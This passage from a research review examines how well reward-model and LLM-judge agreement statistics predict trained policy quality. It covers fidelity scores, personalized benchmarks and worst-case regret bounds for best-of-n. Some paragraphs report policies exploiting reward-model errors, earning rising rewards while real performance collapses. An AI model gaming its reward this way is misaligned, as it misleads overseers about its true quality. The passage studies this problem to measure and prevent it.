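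Scoring reward models by whether the right answer beat every wrong one predicted γ better than scoring them by the share of pairs in the right order, both for the first policy and for a second one based on Llama 3. One badly overrated answer barely changes pairwise accuracy, but it can be the answer that best-of-n selects or that a policy learns to produce. Frick and colleagues' low-quantile result is consistent with this, since a low quantile also gives more weight to a reward model's worst failures.

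The design that best predicted over-optimization was not the best predictor of the trained policy's results. Its r² was nearly 0.9 with γ but 0.74 with PPO results, for which another design exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target, and they recommend using γ as a diagnostic rather than a goal. With 14 reward models, the gap could also be due to chance.

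How a reward model assigns scores can matter as much as how accurate the scores are. Liu and colleagues compare reward models that score a whole answer with ones that score each step of the reasoning. Scoring each step often works better for selecting answers, but its advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning, because a policy can learn to exploit errors in the step scores.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

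A generative reward model writes out its reasons before it names the better of two answers, so researchers can check the reasons as well as the verdict. Lai, Huang and colleagues did this in *R-Align* (February 2026). They started with two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks, and used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved steadily, but the one trained with RRM-32B earned higher and higher rewards while its real performance collapsed.

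The reward models differed in the reasons they gave for their verdicts. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each verdict and check whether the reward model's explanation identified the same decisive points. For instance, if someone's presentation went badly, a reward model might correctly prefer the sympathetic reply, but only because that reply used bullet points. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match the reference, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

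Their fidelity score counts a verdict as correct only if the reasons match too:

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons)

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B has an accuracy of 74.7% and a fidelity score of 30.6%, while Qwen3-14B has an accuracy of 74.1% and a fidelity score of 44.5%. The table shows how well each metric correlated with the trained policies' average performance on eight benchmarks.

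| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Fidelity score | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

These correlations appear to cover only seven reward models, and RRM-32B accounts for much of the contrast between accuracy and fidelity. Without it, Lai and colleagues' figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity still has the higher correlation on all three benchmarks, but accuracy no longer looks useless.

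Two of the remaining six reward models also came from the paper's proposed method, which rewards a model during training only when its verdict and its reasons are both right. The stronger of these produced the best policy, with an average of 61.7, against 59.4 with a reward model of the same size trained on verdicts alone. So the evidence that training on reasons helps is more direct than the evidence that the fidelity score predicts results for unrelated reward models. The score also requires a strong model to supply the reference explanations, and it does not apply to a reward model that outputs only a number.

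### Preferences of individual users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) covers cases where the better answer depends on who is asking. It has 2,830 questions from different users, each with two answers of similar general quality. Only one of them, the chosen answer, meets that user's stated criteria. Human raters scored how well the answers met the criteria, giving the chosen ones 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 and the rejected ones about 1.5.

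Ma and colleagues then trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by PPO with each of six reward models. A larger language model graded the policies' answers against the users' criteria. The table shows how closely each benchmark's ranking of the six reward models matched the ranking of the policies trained with them.

| Benchmark | Spearman's correlation | Weighted tau | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
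| PRISM-Personalized | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | 0.03 | −0.15 | 0.66 |

Weighted tau and NDCG, a measure from web search, give more weight to the top of the ranking. All three statistics compare rankings of reward models. Each reward model's score on the benchmark itself was its pairwise accuracy, so the experiment does not test tau as a way of validating an evaluator.

A Spearman correlation of 0.37 among six reward models could easily arise by chance, although Ma and colleagues describe the link with trained performance as strong. Their narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy reflect the number of questions, and more questions cannot make up for having only six reward models. The NDCG of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, since a benchmark with almost no rank correlation still reached 0.66. The new benchmark also had an advantage over the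 other two because the same user criteria determined both its correct answers and the policies' grades.

### The comparison still missing

No published experiment appears to have compared tau-b, Krippendorff's alpha and weighted kappa as predictors of how good a trained policy will be. Wen and colleagues come closest, but they tested only tau-b, and on scores that rarely tied. The other experiments also provide little evidence about ties, because nearly all of them removed ties from the reference or used data that had none.

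| Study | Reward models | Training | Ties in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Dropped |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Rare, because another reward model supplies the reference |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 in the main test | Policy gradient | Count as correct if the reward model also ties |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Only in the separate Ties questions |
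| Kim and colleagues | 14 | PPO | None, because each pair has a right and a wrong answer |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | RLHF | None, because they left out the Ties questions |
| Ma and colleagues | 6 | PPO | None |

Alpha and weighted kappa would be awkward to test on these reward models because their decimal scores do not share a scale with human ratings. LLM judges that grade on a fixed scale would be better subjects. An experiment could take judges that tie at very different rates, train the same policy on each judge's grades, and compute all the statistics within prompts on that policy's answers. The judges' ties would affect training directly, because a prompt whose answers all got the same grade from a judge would provide no signal.

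The experiment would need many more evaluators than these studies used. With ten evaluators, if a statistic had a correlation of 0.7 with the trained policies' quality, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9. That is far too wide to show that the statistic predicts quality better than one with a correlation of 0.6.

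## What a reported value can guarantee about decisions: worst-case proofs

Worst-case proofs don't need the large sample of evaluators that experiments do, but they answer a different question. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, works out the largest regret a developer could incur by relying on an evaluator, given only its reported agreement and the number of candidates. This worst case covers every evaluator with that agreement, however unlikely.

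### Two decisions and two kinds of bound

Viola considers K candidates tested on T tasks, with real outcomes between 0 and 1. In a per-task choice, the developer uses the candidate that the evaluator scores highest on each task. Best-of-n is a per-task choice where the prompts are the tasks and the n answers to each prompt are the candidates. In a deployment choice, the developer uses the candidate with the highest average score for every task, as when choosing one model to release.

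A value-only bound covers every possible set of real outcomes, so a reader can compute it from the statistic and K. If the developer also publishes the table of real outcomes, a reader can compute a bound for that table that is never looser than the value-only bound. In one of Viola's examples, a GPT-4o judge scored four web-browsing agents on four benchmarks. MMRV is the mean maximum rank violation, a measure of ordering errors defined below.

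| Reported statistic | Bound from the value alone | Bound with the table of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's correlation, 0.965 | 0.33 | 0.146 |
| MMRV, 0.029 | 0.057 | 0.044 |

The judge's actual per-task choices lost nothing.

### A proof for pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy has the shortest proof. Let A be the share of within-task pairs that the evaluator orders correctly. Viola leaves out pairs tied in the reference and counts the evaluator's ties as wrong.

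1. K candidates form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so T tasks have at most T × K(K − 1)/2.
2. The evaluator gets a share 1 − A of these pairs wrong.
3. Whenever it picks a worse candidate, it gets at least one pair wrong on that task, namely its pick and the best candidate.
4. The number of wrong picks is therefore at most (1 − A) × T × K(K − 1)/2, and each costs at most 1.

Dividing by T gives

average regret ≤ (1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2

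With four answers per prompt and 90% accuracy, the bound is 0.1 × 6, or 0.6 of the whole scale. An evaluator can come very close to this bound. Suppose that on six of ten prompts, the answers have qualities of 1, 0.02, 0.01 and 0, and the evaluator swaps the top two answers on those prompts but makes no other mistakes. It orders 54 of the 60 pairs correctly, but its regret is 0.98 on each of those six prompts, for an average of 0.59 across all ten.

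The number of pairs grows quickly with K. Sixteen answers form 120 pairs, so even 99% accuracy guarantees nothing.

The same bound holds for half-credit accuracy if the developer breaks ties at random. A tie between the best answer and one other counts as only half an error, but choosing between them at random loses at most half a point on average.

### Bounds for the other statistics

The MMRV comes from SIMPLER, a simulator for testing robot control programs. For each candidate on each task, the metric takes the largest real gap between that candidate and any other that the evaluator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, or 0 if there are none. The MMRV is the average of these values over all candidates and tasks, so 0 is perfect.

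Suppose an evaluator scores three candidates on three tasks and makes one mistake, swapping the top two candidates on one task, where they differ by 0.2. The largest misranked gap is 0.2 for each of those two candidates on that task and zero in the other seven cases, so the MMRV is (0.2 + 0.2)/9, or about 0.044.

If the evaluator's pick is worse than the best candidate by some amount, the best candidate's largest gap is at least that amount. The regret is therefore at most K times the MMRV. If no other candidate shares the top score, the pick's own largest gap is at least as large too, which halves the bound. In the example, the bound is 3/2 × 0.044, or 0.067, which equals the average regret. Viola compares this evaluator with one that makes such a swap on all three tasks. Both have a correlation of 0.954 with the real outcomes, but the second evaluator's MMRV and regret are three times as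 large.

The table gives the value-only bounds for per-task choices. Pearson's, Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients are pooled over all candidates and tasks. Regret is at most 1.

| Statistic | Largest regret | Bound for a value of 0.9 with K = 4 | Value that guarantees 0.05 with K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRV v, with a single top score | Kv/2 | not comparable | 0.02 or lower |
| Pairwise accuracy A | (1 − A)K(K − 1)/2 | 0.60 | 0.995 |
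| Pearson's r | at most √(K(1 − r²)/2) | 0.62 | 0.99949 |
| Kendall's tau | K√((1 − tau)/2) | 0.89 | 0.9998 |
| Spearman's r_S | K((1 − r_S)/4)^(1/3) | 1 | 0.999996 |

A sharper formula for Pearson's correlation lowers the 0.62 to 0.53.

The Pearson bound has a square root because small mistakes add very little squared error. An evaluator ties an answer with one that is better by g if each score moves g/2 toward the other, which adds 2 × (g/2)², or g²/2. A correlation of r leaves room for such errors to make up a share 1 − r² of the outcomes' total sum of squares, which is at most KT/4. If every task has a squared error of g²/2, then g can be as large as √(K(1 − r²)/2).

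Kendall's bound is loose because pooled tau mostly compares answers to different prompts. If the evaluator prefers an answer near 0 to one near 1 on M prompts, at least M(M + 1)/2 pairs must be discordant, or about (M/KT)² of all pairs. With K = 4 and a tau of 0.9, 5% of pairs are discordant, which is enough to allow this failure on 89% of prompts. Averaging tau within prompts gives a much tighter bound. Without ties, an average of 0.9 means a pairwise accuracy of 0.95, and the bound falls to 0.30. Averaging Pearson's correlation within prompts does not help in the same way, because the formula for its bound is unchanged when the number of candidates is even.

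Viola does not cover weighted kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, but the Pearson bound also applies to quadratic kappa, because a positive quadratic kappa is never higher than Pearson's correlation. The two can be equal, so for decimal scores a given value of kappa guarantees no more than the same value of the correlation. In large samples, the same holds for interval alpha.

### Correlations with many candidates

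As the number of candidates grows, a given correlation allows more total error, but the error needed to cause one wrong pick does not grow. Suppose every prompt has 20 answers, ten right and ten wrong. An evaluator scores the right answers 1, nine of the wrong answers 0, and the last wrong answer 1.01. Its correlation with correctness is 0.90, yet best-of-20 returns a wrong answer every time.

Viola calls a correlation vacuous if an evaluator with that value could incur a loss as large as the whole scale. With K candidates, a correlation r can be non-vacuous only if 1 − r² is less than 2.92/K. The exact limit is 14 candidates at r = 0.9 and 29 at r = 0.95. With more candidates than that, the correlation guarantees nothing.

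| Candidates | 4 | 5 | 10 | 32 | 113 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuous at or below | 0.633 | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.954 | 0.987 |

Viola audited four collections of published evaluations and found that 766 of 798 correlations were vacuous.

| Collection | Candidates | Evaluators | Vacuous correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, 2022–2025 | 10–20 translation systems | Translation metrics | 673 of 702 |
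| DataDecide | 25 training data sets | Results from smaller models | 10 of 13 |
| PPE | 32 answers to each question | Reward models | 70 of 70 |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 15,625 neural network designs | Scores computed without training | 13 of 13 |

The PPE audit is the closest to best-of-n. It covers 14 evaluators on PPE's five right–wrong benchmarks, and the highest pooled correlation was 0.473, below the threshold of 0.954. Using the table of correct and incorrect answers barely helped, since every bound was still 1 except for a bound of 0.992 from one reward model's MMRV on one benchmark.

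Viola also applies this threshold to RewardBench 2, which is not one of the four audits. Here the benchmark is the evaluator and the reward models are the candidates. Scores on RewardBench 2 have a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results over 113 reward models. With 113 candidates, any correlation below 0.987 is vacuous, so 0.87 alone cannot rule out that the reward model with the top benchmark score is the worst at best-of-16. PPE's correlation of 0.80 over nine reward models is also vacuous, because the threshold for nine is about 0.84.

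### How the bounds treat ties

The Kendall and Spearman bounds assume that neither side has ties, so they do not apply to tau-b on typical LLM judge data. Even a perfect average tau-b can guarantee very little. Suppose each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and a judge matches the reference scores on one prompt in ten and ties all four answers on the rest. If the evaluation code drops the prompts where tau-b is undefined, the average tau-b is 1. But a random choice among four tied answers is wrong three quarters of the time, so the average regret is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675.

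The MMRV needs its own tie rule. When the evaluator ties two candidates that really differ, Viola counts a violation for the better one, while SIMPLER counts it for the worse one. The choice of rule can change the value considerably. In the six-answer example, with the reference scores rescaled to 0, 0.5 and 1, the judge ties v with w and x, which are both 0.5 better. Viola's rule records 0.5 for each of w and x, so the MMRV is 1/6, or 0.17. SIMPLER's rule records 0.5 once, for v, and gives 0.08. The bound of K times the MMRV holds under both rules.

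Ties in the reference do not affect the MMRV, because the real gap between tied items is zero. The evaluator with the correct order and no ties therefore has an MMRV of 0, the same as a copy of the reference. This makes the MMRV suitable for best-of-n.

All of Viola's bounds assume that the evaluator's ties are broken in the worst way. If an evaluator ties a right answer with a wrong one, the regret under this assumption is 1, although a random choice would have an average regret of only 0.5. This is harsh for LLM judges. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge had a tie for the top score on 99% of prompts, and no developer would break all of those ties in the worst way. The assumption matters less for reward models, because Viola shows that an evaluator without ties can cause the same worst-case regret for nearly every value of r.

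### Choosing one candidate for every task

Perfect agreement within tasks does not guarantee a good deployment choice. Suppose a developer has to choose between candidates A and B:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, real outcome | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| B, real outcome | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A, evaluator's score | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| B, evaluator's score | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

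The evaluator orders the candidates correctly on both tasks, so its pairwise accuracy is 1 and its MMRV is 0. But B has the higher average score, and deploying it loses 0.35. Stretching the scores on one task can change which candidate has the highest average without changing the order within that task.

Viola proves that no statistic based only on comparisons within tasks can rule out such a loss from its value alone. Even with a perfect MMRV, an evaluator can deploy any candidate that no other candidate beats on every task. In WorldGym, which tested three robot control programs on 17 tasks in a learned video simulator, this allows a regret of 0.52. The pooled correlation was only 0.785, but together with the table of outcomes it guarantees a regret of zero, because it also reflects differences in level between tasks. Pooled agreement is therefore more informative for deployment than for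 best-of-n. Viola recommends publishing both tables or, failing that, the MMRV and each candidate's average real outcome and average score.

A high agreement rate does not guarantee a correct ranking either. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) show in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a judge with 90% agreement can overstate one model's score by 10 points and understate another's by 10. So without further assumptions, its ranking is reliable only for models more than 20 points apart.

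### Worst cases and typical errors

The main objection to these bounds is that real evaluators' errors do not fall where they would cause the greatest loss. Viola accepts this limitation and also analyses evaluators whose scores equal the real outcomes plus normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ.

When σ is small, an error usually changes the choice only if two candidates differ by about σ or less. Such close pairs become rarer in proportion to σ, and each wrong choice adds only about σ of regret, so the expected regret shrinks at least as fast as σ². The expected MMRV bound also shrinks at least that fast. The Pearson bound shrinks only in proportion to σ, because it takes the square root of 1 − r², which shrinks in proportion to σ². Viola reduced σ from 0.08 to 0.01 on nine published tables of outcomes. The ratio of the Pearson bound to the expected regret rose from 31 to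 180, while the ratio for the MMRV bound rose from 4.6 to 6.5.

Landesberg's normal model gives similarly optimistic results. Under that model, a within-prompt correlation of 0.9 recovers 90% of the possible gain from best-of-n for any n, whereas the worst-case bound gives no guarantee when n is fifteen or more.

Errors that affect all candidates equally also do no harm, as with the judge that scored every answer one point too high. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) prove in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* that regret is at most the difference between the evaluator's errors on the best candidate and on the chosen one. They tested 45 trained controllers on each of two simulated movement tasks, using a learned model of the environment as the evaluator. When they increased the number of candidates from 8 to 32, regret fell from 0.001 to 0.0001 on one task but rose from 0.047 to 0.083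 on the other.

Evaluators can also make systematic errors that are almost as bad as adversarial ones. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that grades yes-or-no questions by comparing each model's answers with its own. Suppose the judge answers 80% of the questions correctly, and two models answer all of those correctly plus some others, for totals of 85% and 95%. The judge marks the extra correct answers as wrong and the models' wrong answers as correct, so it gives the models scores of 95% and 85%, reversing their ranking.

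Worst-case bounds do not show which statistic best tracks actual regret, but Viola's audits provide some evidence. The table gives the tau-b between each statistic's ranking of the evaluators and their ranking by actual per-task regret, using the median where a collection has several tables of outcomes.

| Collection | Pooled correlation | Average within-task correlation | MMRV | Pairwise accuracy |
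|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| DataDecide | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| PPE | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Pairwise accuracy tracked best-of-32 regret on PPE better than the other statistics, even though its worst-case bound there was 1. The MMRV probably did worse because correctness is all or nothing. One overrated wrong answer gives every right answer ranked below it the largest possible gap, so the MMRV barely distinguishes one such mistake from many. The MMRV also tracked regret poorly on NAS-Bench-201, where its tau-b was −0.04, compared with 0.35 for the pooled correlation. All these comparisons used the same outcomes to compute both the statistic and the regret, so they do not test how well a statistic predicts regret on new prompts.

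The bounds do not automatically cover new prompts either. Viola shows that if an evaluator has no regret on 120 randomly sampled prompts, its regret on new prompts is at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. If the bound on the tested prompts is 0.02 instead of zero, the same guarantee requires 333 prompts.

### Best-of-n with a half penalty for ties

Sriraman and Block analyse best-of-n with an error measure that handles ties on both sides. For two random answers from the model, the penalty is 0 if the reward model and the true reward give the same verdict, ½ if only one of them ties the answers, and 1 if they put the answers in opposite orders. In pair counts, the average penalty is

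ε = [D + ½(T_h + T_m)] / all pairs

This is Fagin and colleagues' distance K^(½) divided by the number of pairs. When the reference has no ties, it equals 1 minus half-credit accuracy.

They measure success by win rate, the chance that the chosen answer beats a random answer from the same model, with a tie counting as half a win. Best-of-n makes any given answer at most n times as likely as ordinary sampling does, so the average penalty on the chosen answers is at most nε. The true win rate is therefore at most nε below the win rate according to the reward model's own scores. If the reward model never ties, that apparent win rate is n/(n + 1), which gives

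true win rate ≥ n/(n + 1) − nε

For ε = 0.01, or 99% pairwise accuracy:

| Answers sampled | 4 | 9 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent win rate | 80% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| Guaranteed win rate | 76% | 81% | 78% | 34% |

The guarantee improves as the number of answers increases to nine, then declines. With 90% pairwise accuracy, best-of-4 has a guaranteed win rate of only 40%, below the 50% from choosing at random.

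Despite this decline, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal. In the worst case, no method that only samples answers and looks at their scores can improve on its win-rate regret by more than a logarithmic factor. They also propose a variant that stops the decline, in which the developer samples many answers, keeps a fixed top fraction, such as the best ninth, and chooses one of those at random. This in effect treats the top answers as tied, so drawing more samples no longer concentrates the choice on the few answers that the reward model overrates most.

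Win rate does not measure how much better one answer is than another. Sriraman and Block prove that if quality has no upper limit, a small ε does not limit the loss in average quality. In their example, the reward model gives all of its top answers the same score, although a few are worthless and the rest are extremely valuable. ε is small because the worthless answers are rare and each tie that misses a difference adds only half a penalty. But no method can use the scores to avoid the worthless answers, and the loss from choosing one grows with the value of the others.

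### How many human labels a judge can save

Correlation has a more direct use in estimating a single model's average score. Dorner and colleagues consider a developer with a few correct labels and a large number of cheap verdicts from a judge. The developer averages the judge's verdicts, then uses the labelled answers to estimate and subtract the judge's bias. With yes-or-no labels and verdicts, they prove that no unbiased method using only these data can make the labels worth more than

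1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels without a judge. Here ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the labels on that model's answers, which for binary data equals tau-b.

| Correlation ρ | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible factor | 1.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

They also prove that the factor is at most 2 if the judge's agreement with the labels is between 50% and the model's own score. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. A judge correctly fails the ten wrong answers but also fails ten right ones, so it agrees with 90% of the labels. The correlation is 0.67 and the factor is 1.8, so 100 labels are worth at most 180, however many verdicts the judge provides.

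High agreement may not reduce the number of labels needed. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge passes a random 95% of its answers, the judge's verdicts are correct for about 90% of answers but have zero correlation with whether the answers are right.

In experiments with MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor usually stayed below 2. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it then slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is stronger than the judge. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when there is enough data to train a specialized evaluator.
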